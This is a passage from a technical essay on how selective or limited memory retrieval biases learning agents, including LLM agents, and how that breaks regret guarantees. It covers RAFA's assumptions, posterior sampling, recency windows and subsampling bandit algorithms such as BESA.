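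Overconfidence can distort a learner's beliefs about others. In another of the paper's examples, a learner shares a project with a coworker. Suppose, for illustration, that the learner succeeds at half of its own tasks, the coworker would succeed at 70 percent, and they split the project evenly, so it succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the learner recalls its own failures a quarter as often as its successes, it rates itself at 80 percent. To match the project's record, it must then rate the coworker at 40 percent, so it wrongly concludes that it is the better worker. The learner then delegates less, and when its own share of the work reaches 60 percent, its estimate of the coworker falls to 25 percent. An agent that chooses between doing a job itself and handing it to another agent could make the same mistake.

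Scoring memories by importance tends to favor extreme outcomes, both good and bad. If a gamble's outcomes are symmetric around their average, this bias doesn't change the average the learner recalls, but it makes the gamble look riskier than it is. A learner that dislikes risk may then avoid a gamble it should take, while one that cares only about the average is unaffected.

### Why bad first impressions last

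Learners who repeat what worked become biased against risky and unfamiliar options. After bad early luck with an action, they stop trying it, so their low estimate of it goes uncorrected. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named this bias the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat that sat on a hot stove lid and never again sat on any stove lid, hot or cold. The low averages that Nie and colleagues found in adaptively collected data have the same cause.

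A learner's estimate can be biased even if it only samples an option less often after poor results, rather than avoiding it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) gives an example where payoffs have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries an option twice, then ten more times if the first two payoffs averaged above 0, and only once more otherwise. On average, the ten extra observations shrink a first average of +1 to 1/6, while the single extra observation shrinks a first average of −1 only to −2/3. Across all possible first averages, the final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7 percent of the time.

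The error fades as samples grow, and a Bayesian who allows for sample size is right on average across environments. But Denrell proves that when payoffs and the prior are both normal, most such Bayesians end up with an estimate below the prior mean. The average is still right because a few large overestimates offset many small underestimates.

Forgetting can help here. Denrell and March note that less reliable recall makes a learner more willing to try risky and new things, but also makes it stick longer with options that are truly bad. Fudenberg and colleagues make this precise in their work on selective memory. Suppose remedy A is known to work 60 percent of the time, and the learner initially expects more from B, which works 80 percent of the time. A few early failures bring its estimate of B below 0.6. A learner that keeps a permanent record but gives each observation too little weight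 can then stay with A for good, but one that recalls each experience at random will sooner or later recall none of its tries of B, return to its prior and try B again, so it can't settle on A. The same mechanism hurt the agent in the previous section, which kept retrying restarts after a recency rule hid the old failures.

A filter that hides failures may keep a learner from abandoning an action that had an unlucky start, but it also stops the learner from correcting overestimates. The learner keeps using an overrated action even as it keeps failing, because the failures never reach the prompt.

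### A random sample of fixed size

In the models so far, the recalled sample grows with the history. They therefore don't describe an agent that retrieves a fixed number of entries, even if it selects them at random. *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2026) analyzes this case. After t experiences, the learner recalls each with probability k/t, so it recalls about k of them however long its history is. In the long run, the number of recalled experiences with a given action and outcome follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many of a large number of independent, individually unlikely events occur. Its mean is the product of k, the share of tasks in which the learner took that action, and the probability of that outcome.

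The learner's beliefs never settle, because each task brings a new sample, but the frequency with which it takes each action can settle. The paper defines a stochastic memory equilibrium as a set of action frequencies that produce samples leading the learner to choose its actions at those same frequencies. It proves that if the frequencies converge, they converge to such an equilibrium.

In the simplest example, one action always succeeds, the other always fails, and recalling a single try reveals which is which. With k = 1, the learner recalls nothing 37 percent of the time and then guesses, so it picks the good action about 82 percent of the time, however long it runs. Adding a second bad action lowers this to 69 percent because the learner has more options to keep track of. With perfect memory, it would find the good action and stay with it in both cases.

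The paper doesn't calculate regret, but an inference about it follows directly. Suppose the frequencies have settled and some possible sample d leads the learner to choose an action whose average reward is Δ below the best. The probability P(d) of drawing that sample no longer falls as the history grows. After T tasks, the expected regret is therefore at least about

T × P(d) × Δ,

which grows linearly with T. In the example with one good and one bad action, the learner loses about 184 successes in every 1,000 tasks, no matter how many tasks came before.

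An agent that recalls only a few past cases can't reliably keep using the better of two methods, even after learning to. Suppose method A works half the time and method B works 80 percent of the time, and the agent has used B so consistently that B fills almost the whole store. If it recalls five cases per task (k = 5), it sees on average four successes and one failure of B, and nothing about A. With flat priors on both methods, it prefers A whenever it recalls more failures than successes of B, which happens in 4.7 percent of tasks. It therefore loses at least 140 successes per 10,000 tasks. If B never comes to fill the store, the agent must be using A regularly, so its regret still grows linearly.

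The slope falls quickly as k increases. With k = 50, bad draws of this kind occur in fewer than one task in 20,000. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, as k increases without limit, any equilibrium that the learner's frequencies approach is self-confirming, so the learner can still hold wrong beliefs about actions it hasn't tried. Some bandit algorithms keep regret low by using larger subsamples as the history grows.

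Recalling only small samples can also lead an agent to stop using a useful action. Suppose a diagnostic finds the fault one time in five and is worth using, but the agent doubts that it works unless it recalls at least one success. Each use then leads, through later recall, to at most k/5 further uses on average. The paper's formula shows that with k = 5, the agent eventually stops using the diagnostic. With k = 10, it can keep using the diagnostic in 80 percent of tasks. Reminders help most when use is rare. If the system adds one randomly chosen past use of the diagnostic to the prompt in a tenth of tasks, the agent with k = 5 uses it in 19 percent of tasks instead of never.

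Biased selection can also help when memory is limited. Consider two risky options that both pay 1 on average. One pays 2 half the time, and the other pays 20 one time in twenty. The agent compares each separately with a safe payment of 0.49, and initially believes there is a 50 percent chance that the risky option never pays anything. With k = 8, the equilibrium condition implies that the agent uses the first option 98 percent of the time but the second only 24 percent, because most samples contain no rare reward. If the rule were five times as likely to retrieve each success and treated failures as before, use of the second option would rise to about 80 percent. Fudenberg and colleagues make the general point that favoring extreme memories can offset the neglect of rare events, and that this benefit exists only because memory is limited.

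Their model can also include rehearsal, in which recalling an experience makes it more likely to be recalled again in the next period. In a task with successes and failures, a little rehearsal produces streaks, because recalling a success today makes the same action more likely both today and tomorrow. *Generative Agents* restarts a memory's recency clock each time the memory is retrieved, which could have a similar effect.

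### Learners who know their own recall rule

A learner that knows how its recall works can treat a missing memory as evidence. *Memory Manipulation* (Leung, 2026) studies Bayesian learners of this kind. Suppose a store holds one test report on a library that is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and the report is right 80 percent of the time. The retrieval rule returns a favorable report with probability 0.9 and an unfavorable one with probability 0.1. If the search returns nothing, a naive agent keeps the probability that the library is sound at 50 percent, while an agent that knows the rule lowers it to 26 percent, because a favorable report would probably have been returned. Leung proves that no recall rule can shift such a learner's average posterior away from the prior.

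A learner that knows the rule can still reach the wrong conclusion if it doesn't know how many memories it has. Suppose the agent expects the number of reports to follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, but the store holds 100 and the library is faulty. A typical search returns 18 favorable reports and 8 unfavorable ones. The agent allows only for as many missing reports as it expects, so it gives odds of more than 8,000 to 1 that the library is sound. Leung proves that when the filter is strong enough, such a learner becomes certain of the wrong answer as its memory grows. If the agent had known that 74 reports were missing, it would have been almost certain that the library was faulty. A memory system could easily supply that count.

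Partial awareness may not help. In an appendix to the selective-memory paper, Fudenberg and colleagues show that a learner who knows it forgets, but thinks it forgets unselectively, has the same equilibria as one who is unaware of forgetting. A partial correction can even make matters worse. In their example, a job succeeds 20 percent of the time if done quickly and 40 percent of the time if done carefully, and declining it is best. The learner recalls every success and 3 percent of the failures. A naive learner may decline the job or do the quick version, at an average loss of 0.6. A learner who thinks it recalls 12 percent of the failures lowers its estimate for the quick version to 50 percent, at which point the careful version looks best, at an average loss of 0.8.

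The learner estimates 50 percent because it counts each recalled failure about eight times. If it also knew the total number of attempts and knew that it never forgets a success, it could recover the true 20 percent, as in the filtered build log, even if it were wrong about how often it recalls failures.

### Where the comparison with language models may fail

The learners in both papers by Fudenberg and colleagues are myopic, meaning they take the action that looks best now and never experiment to gain information. A language-model agent may explore deliberately. For learners with full records who use a simplified model of the world, *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) proves that any action a forward-looking learner sustains in the long run is a myopic best choice under some belief that fits its data. Patience may therefore change long-run behavior less than one would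 hope, though that result doesn't cover selective recall. Posterior sampling doesn't solve the problem for an agent that recalls a small fixed sample either, because the naive posterior never becomes narrow. If the agent recalls four successes and one failure of B and nothing about A, posterior sampling chooses A 29 percent of the time, whereas the myopic learner would choose B.

The models also assume exact Bayesian updating, which strong language models approach on clearly specified problems but not always on messy logs. The decision rule can matter as much as the memory. In *Reinforcement with Fading Memories*, Xu and Yun (2019) study a non-Bayesian agent that chooses each action with probability roughly proportional to the rewards it remembers from that action. It forgets rewards at random. For four actions with reward rates of 8, 6, 4 and 2 and a small amount of exploration, their formulas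 imply that the agent chooses the best action 81 percent of the time if it reconsiders often relative to how fast it forgets. If it reconsiders rarely, the share falls to 37 percent, because by the time it chooses again it has forgotten the rewards from every action except its latest choice.

The selective-memory model assumes that the learner recalls each item independently, which is its assumption least like real retrieval. Top-k retrieval returns a fixed number of entries, so storing one more success can push a failure out of the prompt. In the selective-memory model, even if each failure is only a quarter as likely to be recalled as each success, the number of recalled failures keeps growing as more are stored. Under top-k retrieval, the agent sees no failures once the store holds k successes that score higher than every failure.

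Top-k retrieval is also usually deterministic. The learner in the model draws a new random sample for each task, so one misleading sample has a limited effect. An agent that repeats the same query gets the same entries until new ones displace them, so it repeats its mistakes. Its choices may look more stable than the theory predicts, but it lacks the random forgetting that lets that learner return to an action it wrongly gave up.

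## What regret proofs require of the history

Some papers prove that a language-model agent will explore enough to keep its regret low. The proofs assume that the agent bases its beliefs on its whole history, so they don't cover an agent that retrieves a few memories per task. *Reason for Future, Act for Now* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the fullest proofs, for an agent design called RAFA. At each step, RAFA prompts a language model with a memory buffer of everything that has happened so far. It plans several steps ahead, takes the first planned action and adds the result to the buffer.

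### Two assumptions and a bound

The theorem treats the environment as a Markov decision process. In state s, an action a produces a reward r and a new state s′, with probabilities that depend on the unknown θ. A bandit is the special case with a single state. The true environment, θ*, is drawn from the prior and never changes.

Assumption 5.3, which Liu and colleagues call posterior alignment, concerns the model's predictions. For every dataset D of past interactions in the prompt, the model must predict exactly what Bayes' rule predicts:

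P_LLM(s′, r | D, s, a) = the average of p(s′, r | s, a, θ) over θ drawn from p(θ | D)

After 12 successes in 24 cache clears, for example, the model must predict that the next one will work with probability 0.50.

Assumption 5.9 replaces this in a variant of RAFA that uses posterior sampling. It requires a procedure that turns D into a sampled environment θ̂. Given D, the sampled environment must be independent of the true one and have the same distribution:

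p(θ̂ = θ | D) = p(θ* = θ | D) for every θ

Strictly, the paper requires this only of the value each environment assigns to an action. As an approximation, it suggests the bootstrap, which resamples the buffer with replacement.

Let H_t be the history after t steps, and let U_t be the entropy of p(θ | H_t), a measure of how widely the posterior is spread. The regret of the posterior-sampling variant, averaged over environments drawn from the prior, is then

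Regret(T) = O( L√(U₀ − U_T)/(1 − γ) × √T + εT/(1 − γ) + L(U₀ − U_T)/(1 − γ) ),

where U₀ − U_T is also an average. The O hides constant factors, L limits the size of rewards and values, γ is the weight on a reward one step later, and ε is the planner's error. If ε is no larger than about 1/√T, regret grows roughly with the square root of time. A run 100 times as long then has about ten times the regret, so the average loss per step falls tenfold.

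Under Assumption 5.3 without sampling, the leading term also has a factor of κ + 1, where κ measures how well accurate predictions along the agent's own path carry over to the states the best policy would visit. Adding a bonus for informative actions removes this factor.

Models meet Assumption 5.3 only approximately. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models without reasoning did not update accurately in context. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B-it matched the study's ideal reference agent throughout a simulated scientific search. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that pretrained models violate exchangeability, the rule that reordering interchangeable observations shouldn't change a prediction.

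### Where the proof uses the whole buffer

The argument is easiest to follow for a bandit with posterior sampling. Let best(θ) be the success rate of the best action in environment θ. The agent takes the action that is best in θ̂, so its regret on one task is

[best(θ*) − best(θ̂)] + [best(θ̂) − the true success rate of the chosen action].

The left bracket averages zero because θ̂ and θ* have the same distribution given the history. In the build-repair example, the better remedy has an average success rate of 0.76 under the full posterior, and an agent that samples from that posterior also expects 0.76 on average. The agent loses about 0.03 successes per task.

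If the prompt contains only the 17 successes, the agent expects an average success rate of 0.95. It mostly picks cache clearing, succeeds only 58 percent of the time, and loses 0.18 successes per task. The left bracket is now −0.19 and the right one is 0.37.

The proof bounds the right bracket by showing that an agent can't keep making large errors without learning from them. The information gain from trying an action is how much its outcome is expected to reduce the posterior's entropy. Liu and colleagues show that the posterior variance of an action's predicted value is at most 2L² times this information gain. So if the agent is very unsure what an action is worth, trying it must be informative.

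These gains add up to the total fall in entropy. On average,

I(θ; outcome 1 | H₀) + I(θ; outcome 2 | H₁) + … + I(θ; outcome T | H_{T−1}) = U₀ − U_T.

By the chain rule of information, the information gains from the individual tasks add up to the total gain, because each is measured against everything the agent has already seen. The expected loss on each task is at most a constant times the square root of that task's gain. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these T square roots add up to at most √(T × total gain), which gives the √T in the theorem.

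An agent that forgets can learn the same thing many times. The learner from the previous section recalls about one random experience per task and has to tell an action that always succeeds from one that always fails. One try provides the only bit of information to be learned, so if the learner recalled its whole buffer, its gains over 1,000 tasks would add up to one bit. But it recalls nothing in 37 percent of tasks and gains the same bit again each time, so its gains, measured against what it recalls, add up to about 370 bits. This total grows in proportion to the number of tasks T, so the bound √(T × total gain) also grows in proportion to T and no longer guarantees anything better than linear regret.

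Using the selection-aware posterior would fix only part of the proof. Given the retrieved set, an environment drawn from this posterior has the same distribution as the true one, so the left bracket again averages zero. But the information gains still don't add up to a fixed total, because tonight's retrieved set may leave out evidence that last night's contained. A uniform subsample of fixed size has the same problem.

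The theorem allows one kind of incomplete context. RAFA keeps using an old copy of its buffer until new entries have reduced the posterior's entropy by more than one bit. A further assumption ensures that information gains calculated from the old copy are too large by at most a constant factor. The number of updates is limited because the entropy can fall by one bit only so many times. Unlike the old copy, which is complete up to an earlier point, a retrieved set may have gaps anywhere, and the entropy given that set can rise as well as fall.

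### An ideal predictor with the wrong dataset

A model can meet Assumption 5.3 on every dataset without the theorem applying to it. The assumption covers only how the model responds to the dataset it sees, and the proof also requires that dataset to be the history, H_t. Given a retrieved set S, an ideal model returns the naive posterior, p(θ | S). If S contains only the successes, the model predicts that cache clearing works 93 percent of the time. This prediction satisfies the assumption, but the proof requires p(θ | H_t), which gives 50 percent.

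Liu and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem that doesn't assume posterior alignment. Instead, the model learns to predict outcomes from N training examples, each of which pairs an unbroken buffer from the start of a run with the next outcome. This adds a regret term proportional to

ζ × √(log(number of candidate models)/N) × T.

The factor ζ compares how often the agent encounters each combination of buffer, state and action with how often that combination appeared in the training data. A buffer with the failures removed may be so rare in the training data that ζ is very large or infinite. Training on retrieved sets paired with the outcomes that followed would help, because the best predictor of those outcomes uses the selection-aware posterior, but the information gains still wouldn't sum as the proof requires.

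### The same requirement in newer guarantees

Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, study a coding model that writes a program, runs tests, reads the results and tries again. They treat this loop as posterior sampling, in which the model picks each program with the probability that it is the best one given the task description and all earlier results. Their bound is

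Regret(T) ≤ β√(T × Γ_T) + TΔ,

where β depends on the number of possible programs and Γ_T is the total uncertainty about the programs tried, given the history at each step. The linear term, TΔ, comes from ambiguity in the task description, which no amount of testing can resolve. They estimate Δ at about 31 percentage points on BigCodeBenchHard, 5 on SWE-bench Verified and close to zero on LeetCodeDataset, whose descriptions include worked examples. In the main experiments, the model compressed long test reports before reading them, so even there the prompt held less than the history in the theorem.

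Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves a different kind of result about agents that play a game repeatedly. The proof assumes that each agent updates a belief about its opponents' strategies from the realized history, samples one strategy and plays the best response to it. Under further conditions, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. The proof also requires the belief to settle on the opponent's true strategy or one that calls for the same response. In Kang's experiments, a single unexpected move is enough to rule out a wrong strategy. If retrieval later leaves that move out, the agent has to consider the wrong strategy again.

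Some theorems allow for imperfect beliefs by charging the agent for them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, have a sequence model fill in the outcomes the agent hasn't seen, fit a policy to the completed table and follow that policy for one step. They limit the average regret per step to

√(|A| × h/(2T)) + √(2 × excess loss),

where |A| is the number of actions and h is the entropy of the best policy's choices. The excess loss measures how much worse the model predicts outcomes than the true distribution does, added up over every action and step. This penalty does not vanish as T grows.

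The theorem covers any sequence model, Bayesian or not, so it can cover some models with limited memory. Suppose a model predicts each action's next outcome from that action's latest 50 outcomes. For success-or-failure outcomes, this adds about 0.01 units of log loss per prediction. With two actions and 10,000 steps, the excess loss is about 190, and the penalty is nearly 20. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so the bound holds but is too loose to be useful.

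*Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) has a similar term that sums the gap between the agent's actual policy and the ideal one at each step. If retrieval keeps that gap above a constant, the bound grows linearly with time.

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, build posterior sampling from three language-model calls. One model samples a plausible environment, another acts as if that environment were real, and a third updates a written description of what the agent knows and doesn't know. The classic guarantees for posterior sampling rely on the posterior given the entire history. This agent instead uses the written description, which the paper distinguishes from a true posterior, so whether the guarantees carry over depends on what the description leaves out.

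Papers on retrieval agents also contain proofs, but mostly about quantities other than regret, such as the values an agent assigns to its memories. These values can converge while the agent still neglects the best action. Zhang and colleagues prove that the value MemRL learns for each memory converges once the retrieval policy has settled. *MemQ* (2026) proves convergence when the record of which memories contributed to which others is fixed. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) gives guarantees for an idealized bandit that never changes, and distinguishes this bandit from its actual system, whose memory keeps changing.

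### How a small error can cause linear regret

A retrieved set might seem good enough if it gave a posterior close to the full one. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, show that being close isn't enough. They suppose that the agent samples from an approximation Q instead of the exact posterior P, and they measure the error by the α-divergence:

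D_α(P, Q) = (1 − ∫ p(x)^α q(x)^{1−α} dx) / (α(1 − α))

The value of α determines which errors count most. As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P, Q), the average of log(p/q) under P. It is large when Q assigns very little probability to something plausible under P. As α approaches 0, the divergence becomes KL(Q, P), which is large when Q assigns substantial probability to something very unlikely under P.

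For α above 0, Phan and colleagues construct an approximation that explores too much. They take the exact posterior and move a little probability from environments where the better arm wins to those where the worse arm wins. If P is almost certain which arm is better, Q can give the worse arm a 1 percent chance of being best while adding only about 0.01 to KL(P, Q). The agent then picks the worse arm once every 100 steps forever. More data doesn't help, because the approximation adds the error again after each update.

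In their counterexample for α below 1, the agent explores too little. Suppose arm 1 is better, but the prior gives arm 2 a probability z of being better, and arm 2's rate tells the agent nothing about the difference between the arms. The approximation keeps only the environments in which arm 2 is better, so the agent always picks arm 2. It learns arm 2's rate ever more precisely but never learns which arm is better, so the exact posterior probability that arm 2 is better stays at z. The approximation error KL(Q, P) stays at log(1/z), which is 0.69 for z = 0.5 and 0.01 for z = 0.99. Regret grows linearly with time in both cases.

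In a simulation with two arms whose normally distributed rewards averaged 0.6 and 0.5, two agents started with a prior that favored the worse arm. One used a posterior 4.5 times too wide, and the other used a posterior 0.3 times the proper width. Over 100 steps, both had more regret than exact posterior sampling. The agent with the wide posterior kept trying the worse arm too often, while the agent with the narrow posterior mostly stuck with the worse arm.

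Forced exploration can fix the problem when α is 0 or less. At step t, the agent picks an arm uniformly at random with probability p_t, where p_t shrinks to zero but its sum over all steps is infinite. With p_t = 1/t, the agent makes about ten forced choices in 10,000 steps. Under standard conditions on the prior and rewards, this is enough for the exact posterior P to concentrate on the best arm. An approximation with bounded error of this kind must then concentrate on the same arm, because the error would grow without limit if the approximation gave real weight to an arm with almost no weight under P. Regret is then sublinear, even if the allowed error is large.

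This remedy doesn't carry over to a retrieved set of fixed size. As the history grows, the full posterior concentrates on the better arm, while the agent may keep picking the worse one with a roughly constant probability. The divergence KL(Q, P) then grows past any constant bound. The evidence from forced choices can also drop out of the retrieved set.

### A window of recent steps

The same selection rule, such as a recency rule, can cause opposite errors. Suppose clearing the cache works 60 percent of the time and pinning the library works 50 percent of the time. The agent starts with a flat prior for both, uses posterior sampling, and sees only its latest 50 repairs.

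If pinning has dropped out of the window, the window holds 50 cache clears with about 30 successes. The posterior mean for clearing is about 31/52, or 0.60, while the posterior for pinning is flat again. A draw from the flat posterior exceeds the draw for clearing about 40 percent of the time, so the agent usually tries pinning again within two or three tasks. That try stays in the window for the next 50 tasks. The agent therefore tries the worse remedy roughly once every 53 tasks or more often, however much experience it has.

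The agent loses 0.1 successes on average each time it tries pinning, so it loses at least about 19 successes in every 10,000 tasks. The real loss is much larger, because the agent also sometimes chooses pinning while earlier pins are still in the window. If the window held 24 successes in 40 cache clears and 5 successes in 10 pins, the agent would choose pinning about 27 percent of the time. At that rate, it would lose 270 successes in every 10,000 tasks. If it used the whole history, it would try pinning less and less often.

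Suppose pinning works 90 percent of the time and clearing 80 percent, and the agent is greedy, always taking the action with the highest posterior mean. After months of successful pinning, an outage makes pinning unavailable for 50 tasks. By the end, the window holds only cache clears, so the mean for clearing is about 0.79 and the mean for pinning has returned to 0.5.

The agent will keep clearing the cache unless clearing succeeds in fewer than 25 of its latest 50 tries. The chance of this at any given task is about one in two million, so the agent loses 0.1 successes per task almost indefinitely. An agent with the whole history would go back to pinning as soon as the outage ended.

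The window therefore makes the posterior sampler explore too much and the greedy agent too little. Both treat the forgotten remedy as unknown and give it a flat posterior with a mean of 0.5. The sampler often draws a high value from that posterior and retries the remedy, while the greedy agent compares only means and never picks it over a remedy that is working well. With a prior mean of 0.95, the greedy agent would retry pinning as soon as it disappeared from the window.

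Forced exploration could help the greedy agent recover only if the exploration continued at a steady rate. The agent typically needs three recent successes with pinning, and no failures, before pinning looks better than clearing. If it picks at random with probability 1/t, the forced tries soon become too rare for three to fall within one window. If it picked at random in one task out of 25, it would eventually recover. It would then lose only about 20 successes per 10,000 tasks to the random choices, though regret would still grow linearly.

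### When the proof fails but the agent doesn't

A regret theorem gives sufficient conditions for low regret. Breaking one removes the guarantee but doesn't show that regret will be high. Phan and colleagues make the same point about their counterexamples, which show that low regret isn't guaranteed when the error is small, but not that it's impossible. They chose their approximations to do harm, and a real retrieval rule may make milder errors. The broken proof alone would not have shown the losses in the window examples, which follow from calculations about those particular agents.

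Some retrieval rules break the assumptions without causing lasting harm. One is the filter that keeps every success and a quarter of the failures, if the retrieved set grows with the history. The agent's expectations stay too high, so the left bracket in the regret formula no longer averages zero. But the filter preserves the ranking of the remedies, so posterior sampling should still settle on the better one as evidence accumulates.

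Other rules leave out only evidence that is irrelevant to the decision. If success rates on Linux and Windows are unrelated and the agent knows this, retrieving every Linux repair gives the same posterior for a Linux build as the full history would. The proof then applies to each system separately, but it fails again if the rule retrieves only the 50 most similar Linux repairs.

A recency window can even do better than the whole history when the environment changes. *RegimeCouncil* (2026) analyzes an agent whose environment switches between hidden regimes in which different actions are right. If the agent sees only the current prompt, it can't tell the regimes apart and keeps losing reward. If it pools recent outcomes instead, it makes mistakes only after each switch, until its window reflects the new regime. With S switches, a window of W outcomes and a feedback delay of τ, its total regret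 is at most proportional to S × (W + τ). If the number of switches stays fixed while the agent keeps working, its average regret falls toward zero. RAFA's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the environment never changes.

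## Subsamples and summaries that keep a guarantee

An agent can discard most of its history and still have provably low regret if it discards the right part. Some bandit algorithms compare actions using small subsamples of their past rewards, and others replace the rewards with a few running totals.

The standard for judging them is a lower bound that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985, which Chan (2017) restates in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*. Any algorithm that does well across a whole class of problems must eventually have regret of at least about

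log T × Σ (μ* − μₖ) / KL(arm k, best arm), adding over every inferior arm k.

Here μ* and μₖ are the average rewards of the best arm and arm k. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the denominator is small when the two arms' rewards are hard to tell apart. If clearing the cache works 50 percent of the time and pinning the library works 80 percent of the time, the bound is about 1.34 × log T, or 12 lost successes over 10,000 tasks. The learner that recalled five random cases per task lost at least 140 successes. An algorithm whose regret matches the bound in the long run is called asymptotically optimal.

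### A duel on equal evidence

*Sub-sampling for Multi-armed Bandits* (Baransi, Maillard and Mannor, 2014) introduced Best Empirical Sampled Average (BESA), an algorithm that compares arms on equal numbers of results. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) explains that BESA does this because comparing two averages is unfair when one is based on many more observations than the other.

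Suppose the agent has cleared the cache 24 times with 12 successes. It has pinned the library three times with only one success, an unlucky start for a remedy that works 80 percent of the time. One duel goes as follows:

1. The algorithm counts the tries. Clearing the cache has more, so it is the leader, and pinning is the challenger.
2. The algorithm draws three of the 24 cache clears at random, without replacement. Suppose it draws a failure, a success and another failure.
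3. It compares the averages. Both are 1/3, and a tie goes to the challenger.
4. The agent pins the library and records the result. The next duel will use four results for each remedy.

An agent that compared the full averages, 0.50 for clearing the cache and 0.33 for pinning the library, might never pin the library again. In the duel, a random sample of three cache clears includes at most one success half the time, so the agent soon tries pinning again.

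A remedy that really is worse also gets more tries, but they soon become rare. Suppose pinning works only 30 percent of the time and has 6 successes in 20 tries, while the leader has succeeded in half of several thousand. Pinning then wins about 6 percent of duels. With 12 successes in 40 tries, it wins about 0.8 percent. Because this chance falls exponentially with the number of tries, a worse remedy is tried only about log T times in total.

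The duel uses a non-uniform subsample of the history. In the example, it includes every pinning result but only one in eight cache clears. A uniform subsample of six entries from the same 27 would contain no pinning results 45 percent of the time.

The original proof covered only two arms and, according to *Learning Modular Safe Policies in the Bandit Setting* (2019), relied on an unproved lemma. That paper extended the proof to more arms. *Sub-sampling for Efficient Non-Parametric Bandit Exploration* (Baudry, Kaufmann and Maillard, 2020) developed a broader family of duelling algorithms. In each round, the most-tried arm, called the leader, duels every other arm. The agent then tries each arm that beat the leader, or the leader itself if none did.

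The proof by Baudry and colleagues needs two properties. First, the procedure that selects the leader's results must not depend on the rewards. Second, the selections must vary enough over time that a lucky stretch in the leader's record can't decide every duel. They prove that both properties hold when the algorithm picks a random run of consecutive results. This algorithm is asymptotically optimal for success-or-failure rewards, normally distributed rewards with known variance and Poisson-distributed counts, and it doesn't require the reward type as an input.

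Selecting results by outcome can also be safe if it puts the leader at a disadvantage. Chan judges the leader by its worst run of consecutive results of the same length as the challenger's record. For normally distributed rewards with a variance of 1, if the challenger has n of the N total tries, this worst run averages about √(2 log N / n) below the leader's true mean. Other bandit algorithms encourage exploration by adding a bonus of the same size to the challenger's average. Chan proves that the method is asymptotically optimal for a broad class of reward distributions. A filter that keeps only successes favors the leader instead.

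Baudry and colleagues compared several of these methods in simulations of 20,000 steps, averaged over 5,000 runs. The table gives the regret in two problems with success-or-failure rewards.

| Method | Two arms, at 0.9 and 0.8 | Eight arms, one at 0.9 and seven at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | 11.2 | 108.1 |
| Duels on a random run of the leader's results | 11.5 | 105.1 |
| Duels on a random draw without replacement | 11.6 | 106.9 |
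| Duels on the leader's latest results | 12.2 | 119.6 |
| Chan's duels on the leader's worst run | 12.3 | 119.9 |
| BESA, with a knockout tournament for eight arms | 11.7 | 147.5 |

Most of the duelling methods do about as well as posterior sampling, which had the advantage of knowing the type of reward.

### Recency within each action

The simplest of these rules uses the leader's latest results and involves no randomness. In the example, it would compare the three pinning results with the results of the last three cache clears. In *On Limited-Memory Subsampling Strategies for Bandits*, Baudry, Russac and Cappé (2021) prove that this rule is asymptotically optimal in a stable environment for the same broad class of rewards as Chan's method.

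The main difficulty in the proof is that a duel would repeat forever if neither arm got new results. The algorithm prevents this by trying the leader whenever it wins all its duels, with each new result replacing the oldest one in the comparison. With K arms, the leader has always won at least 1/K of the rounds. Suppose pinning failed on its first three tries. It gets another try if the latest three cache clears also failed, which has a probability of 1/8. After every three cache clears, pinning is compared with a completely new set of results. The probability that it loses to thirty such sets in a row is about 2 percent. The algorithm also forces tries of every arm, but only four each in the first million rounds.

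Since the rule rarely needs old results, the agent can delete them. The limited-memory version keeps at most

max(M, C × (log r)²)

results per arm in round r, where M and C are constants. When an arm's record is full, each new result replaces the oldest result for the same arm. With C = 1 and a small M, the limit is 85 results per arm after 10,000 rounds and 191 after a million. The proof only requires the limit to grow faster than log r. In a simulation with success rates of 5 and 15 percent, Baudry and colleagues kept no more than about 135 results per arm over 10,000 steps, with only a slight increase in regret. A limit that stopped growing would leave a constant chance of a misleading comparison, which is also why random recall of bounded size leads to linear regret.

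This explains why recency is harmless here but did damage when an outage pushed every pinning result out of the greedy agent's 50-repair window. If the agent had kept the latest 25 results for each remedy, the outage would not have removed any pinning results, and the agent would usually have returned to pinning at once. A memory store can likewise fetch the latest results for each candidate action, so that frequent use of one action can't displace the evidence about the others.

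### Forgetting in a changing environment

Keeping separate records for each action causes a different problem when the environment changes. Suppose restarting the build machine failed five times in January, and engineers replaced the machine in March. The five failures stay in memory because no newer restarts displace them. Baudry and colleagues note that the agent could then take far too long to notice that a formerly bad action has become the best.

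A modified version therefore uses only results from the last τ rounds, with one window for all arms. Once the old failures fall outside the window, the agent tries restarting again. The window causes retries even when the environment is stable, but without them the agent could miss changes.

The best window length balances two costs. Within each window, the agent needs about log τ tries of an inferior arm to recognize it as inferior, so over T rounds the retries cost about (T/τ) × log τ. After each change, the agent may rely on outdated results for a period proportional to τ, so Γ changes cost about Γτ. Ignoring constants, the two costs balance at

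τ = √(T × log T / Γ).

For T = 10,000 rounds and Γ = 3 changes, the window is about 175 rounds. Baudry and colleagues prove that regret is then at most proportional to √(T × Γ × log T). No algorithm can guarantee better than about √(T × Γ), so this bound is close to the best possible. However, the agent needs to know roughly how many changes to expect to set the window.

The algorithm must also force more exploration than it would in a stable environment, because results keep expiring. It tries every arm a minimum number of times within the window. It also tries a rarely used arm if neither that arm nor the leader has had a new result for a long time, since their duel would otherwise keep repeating. A retrieval system that only fetches the newest entries has neither safeguard.

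### Resampling in place of a posterior

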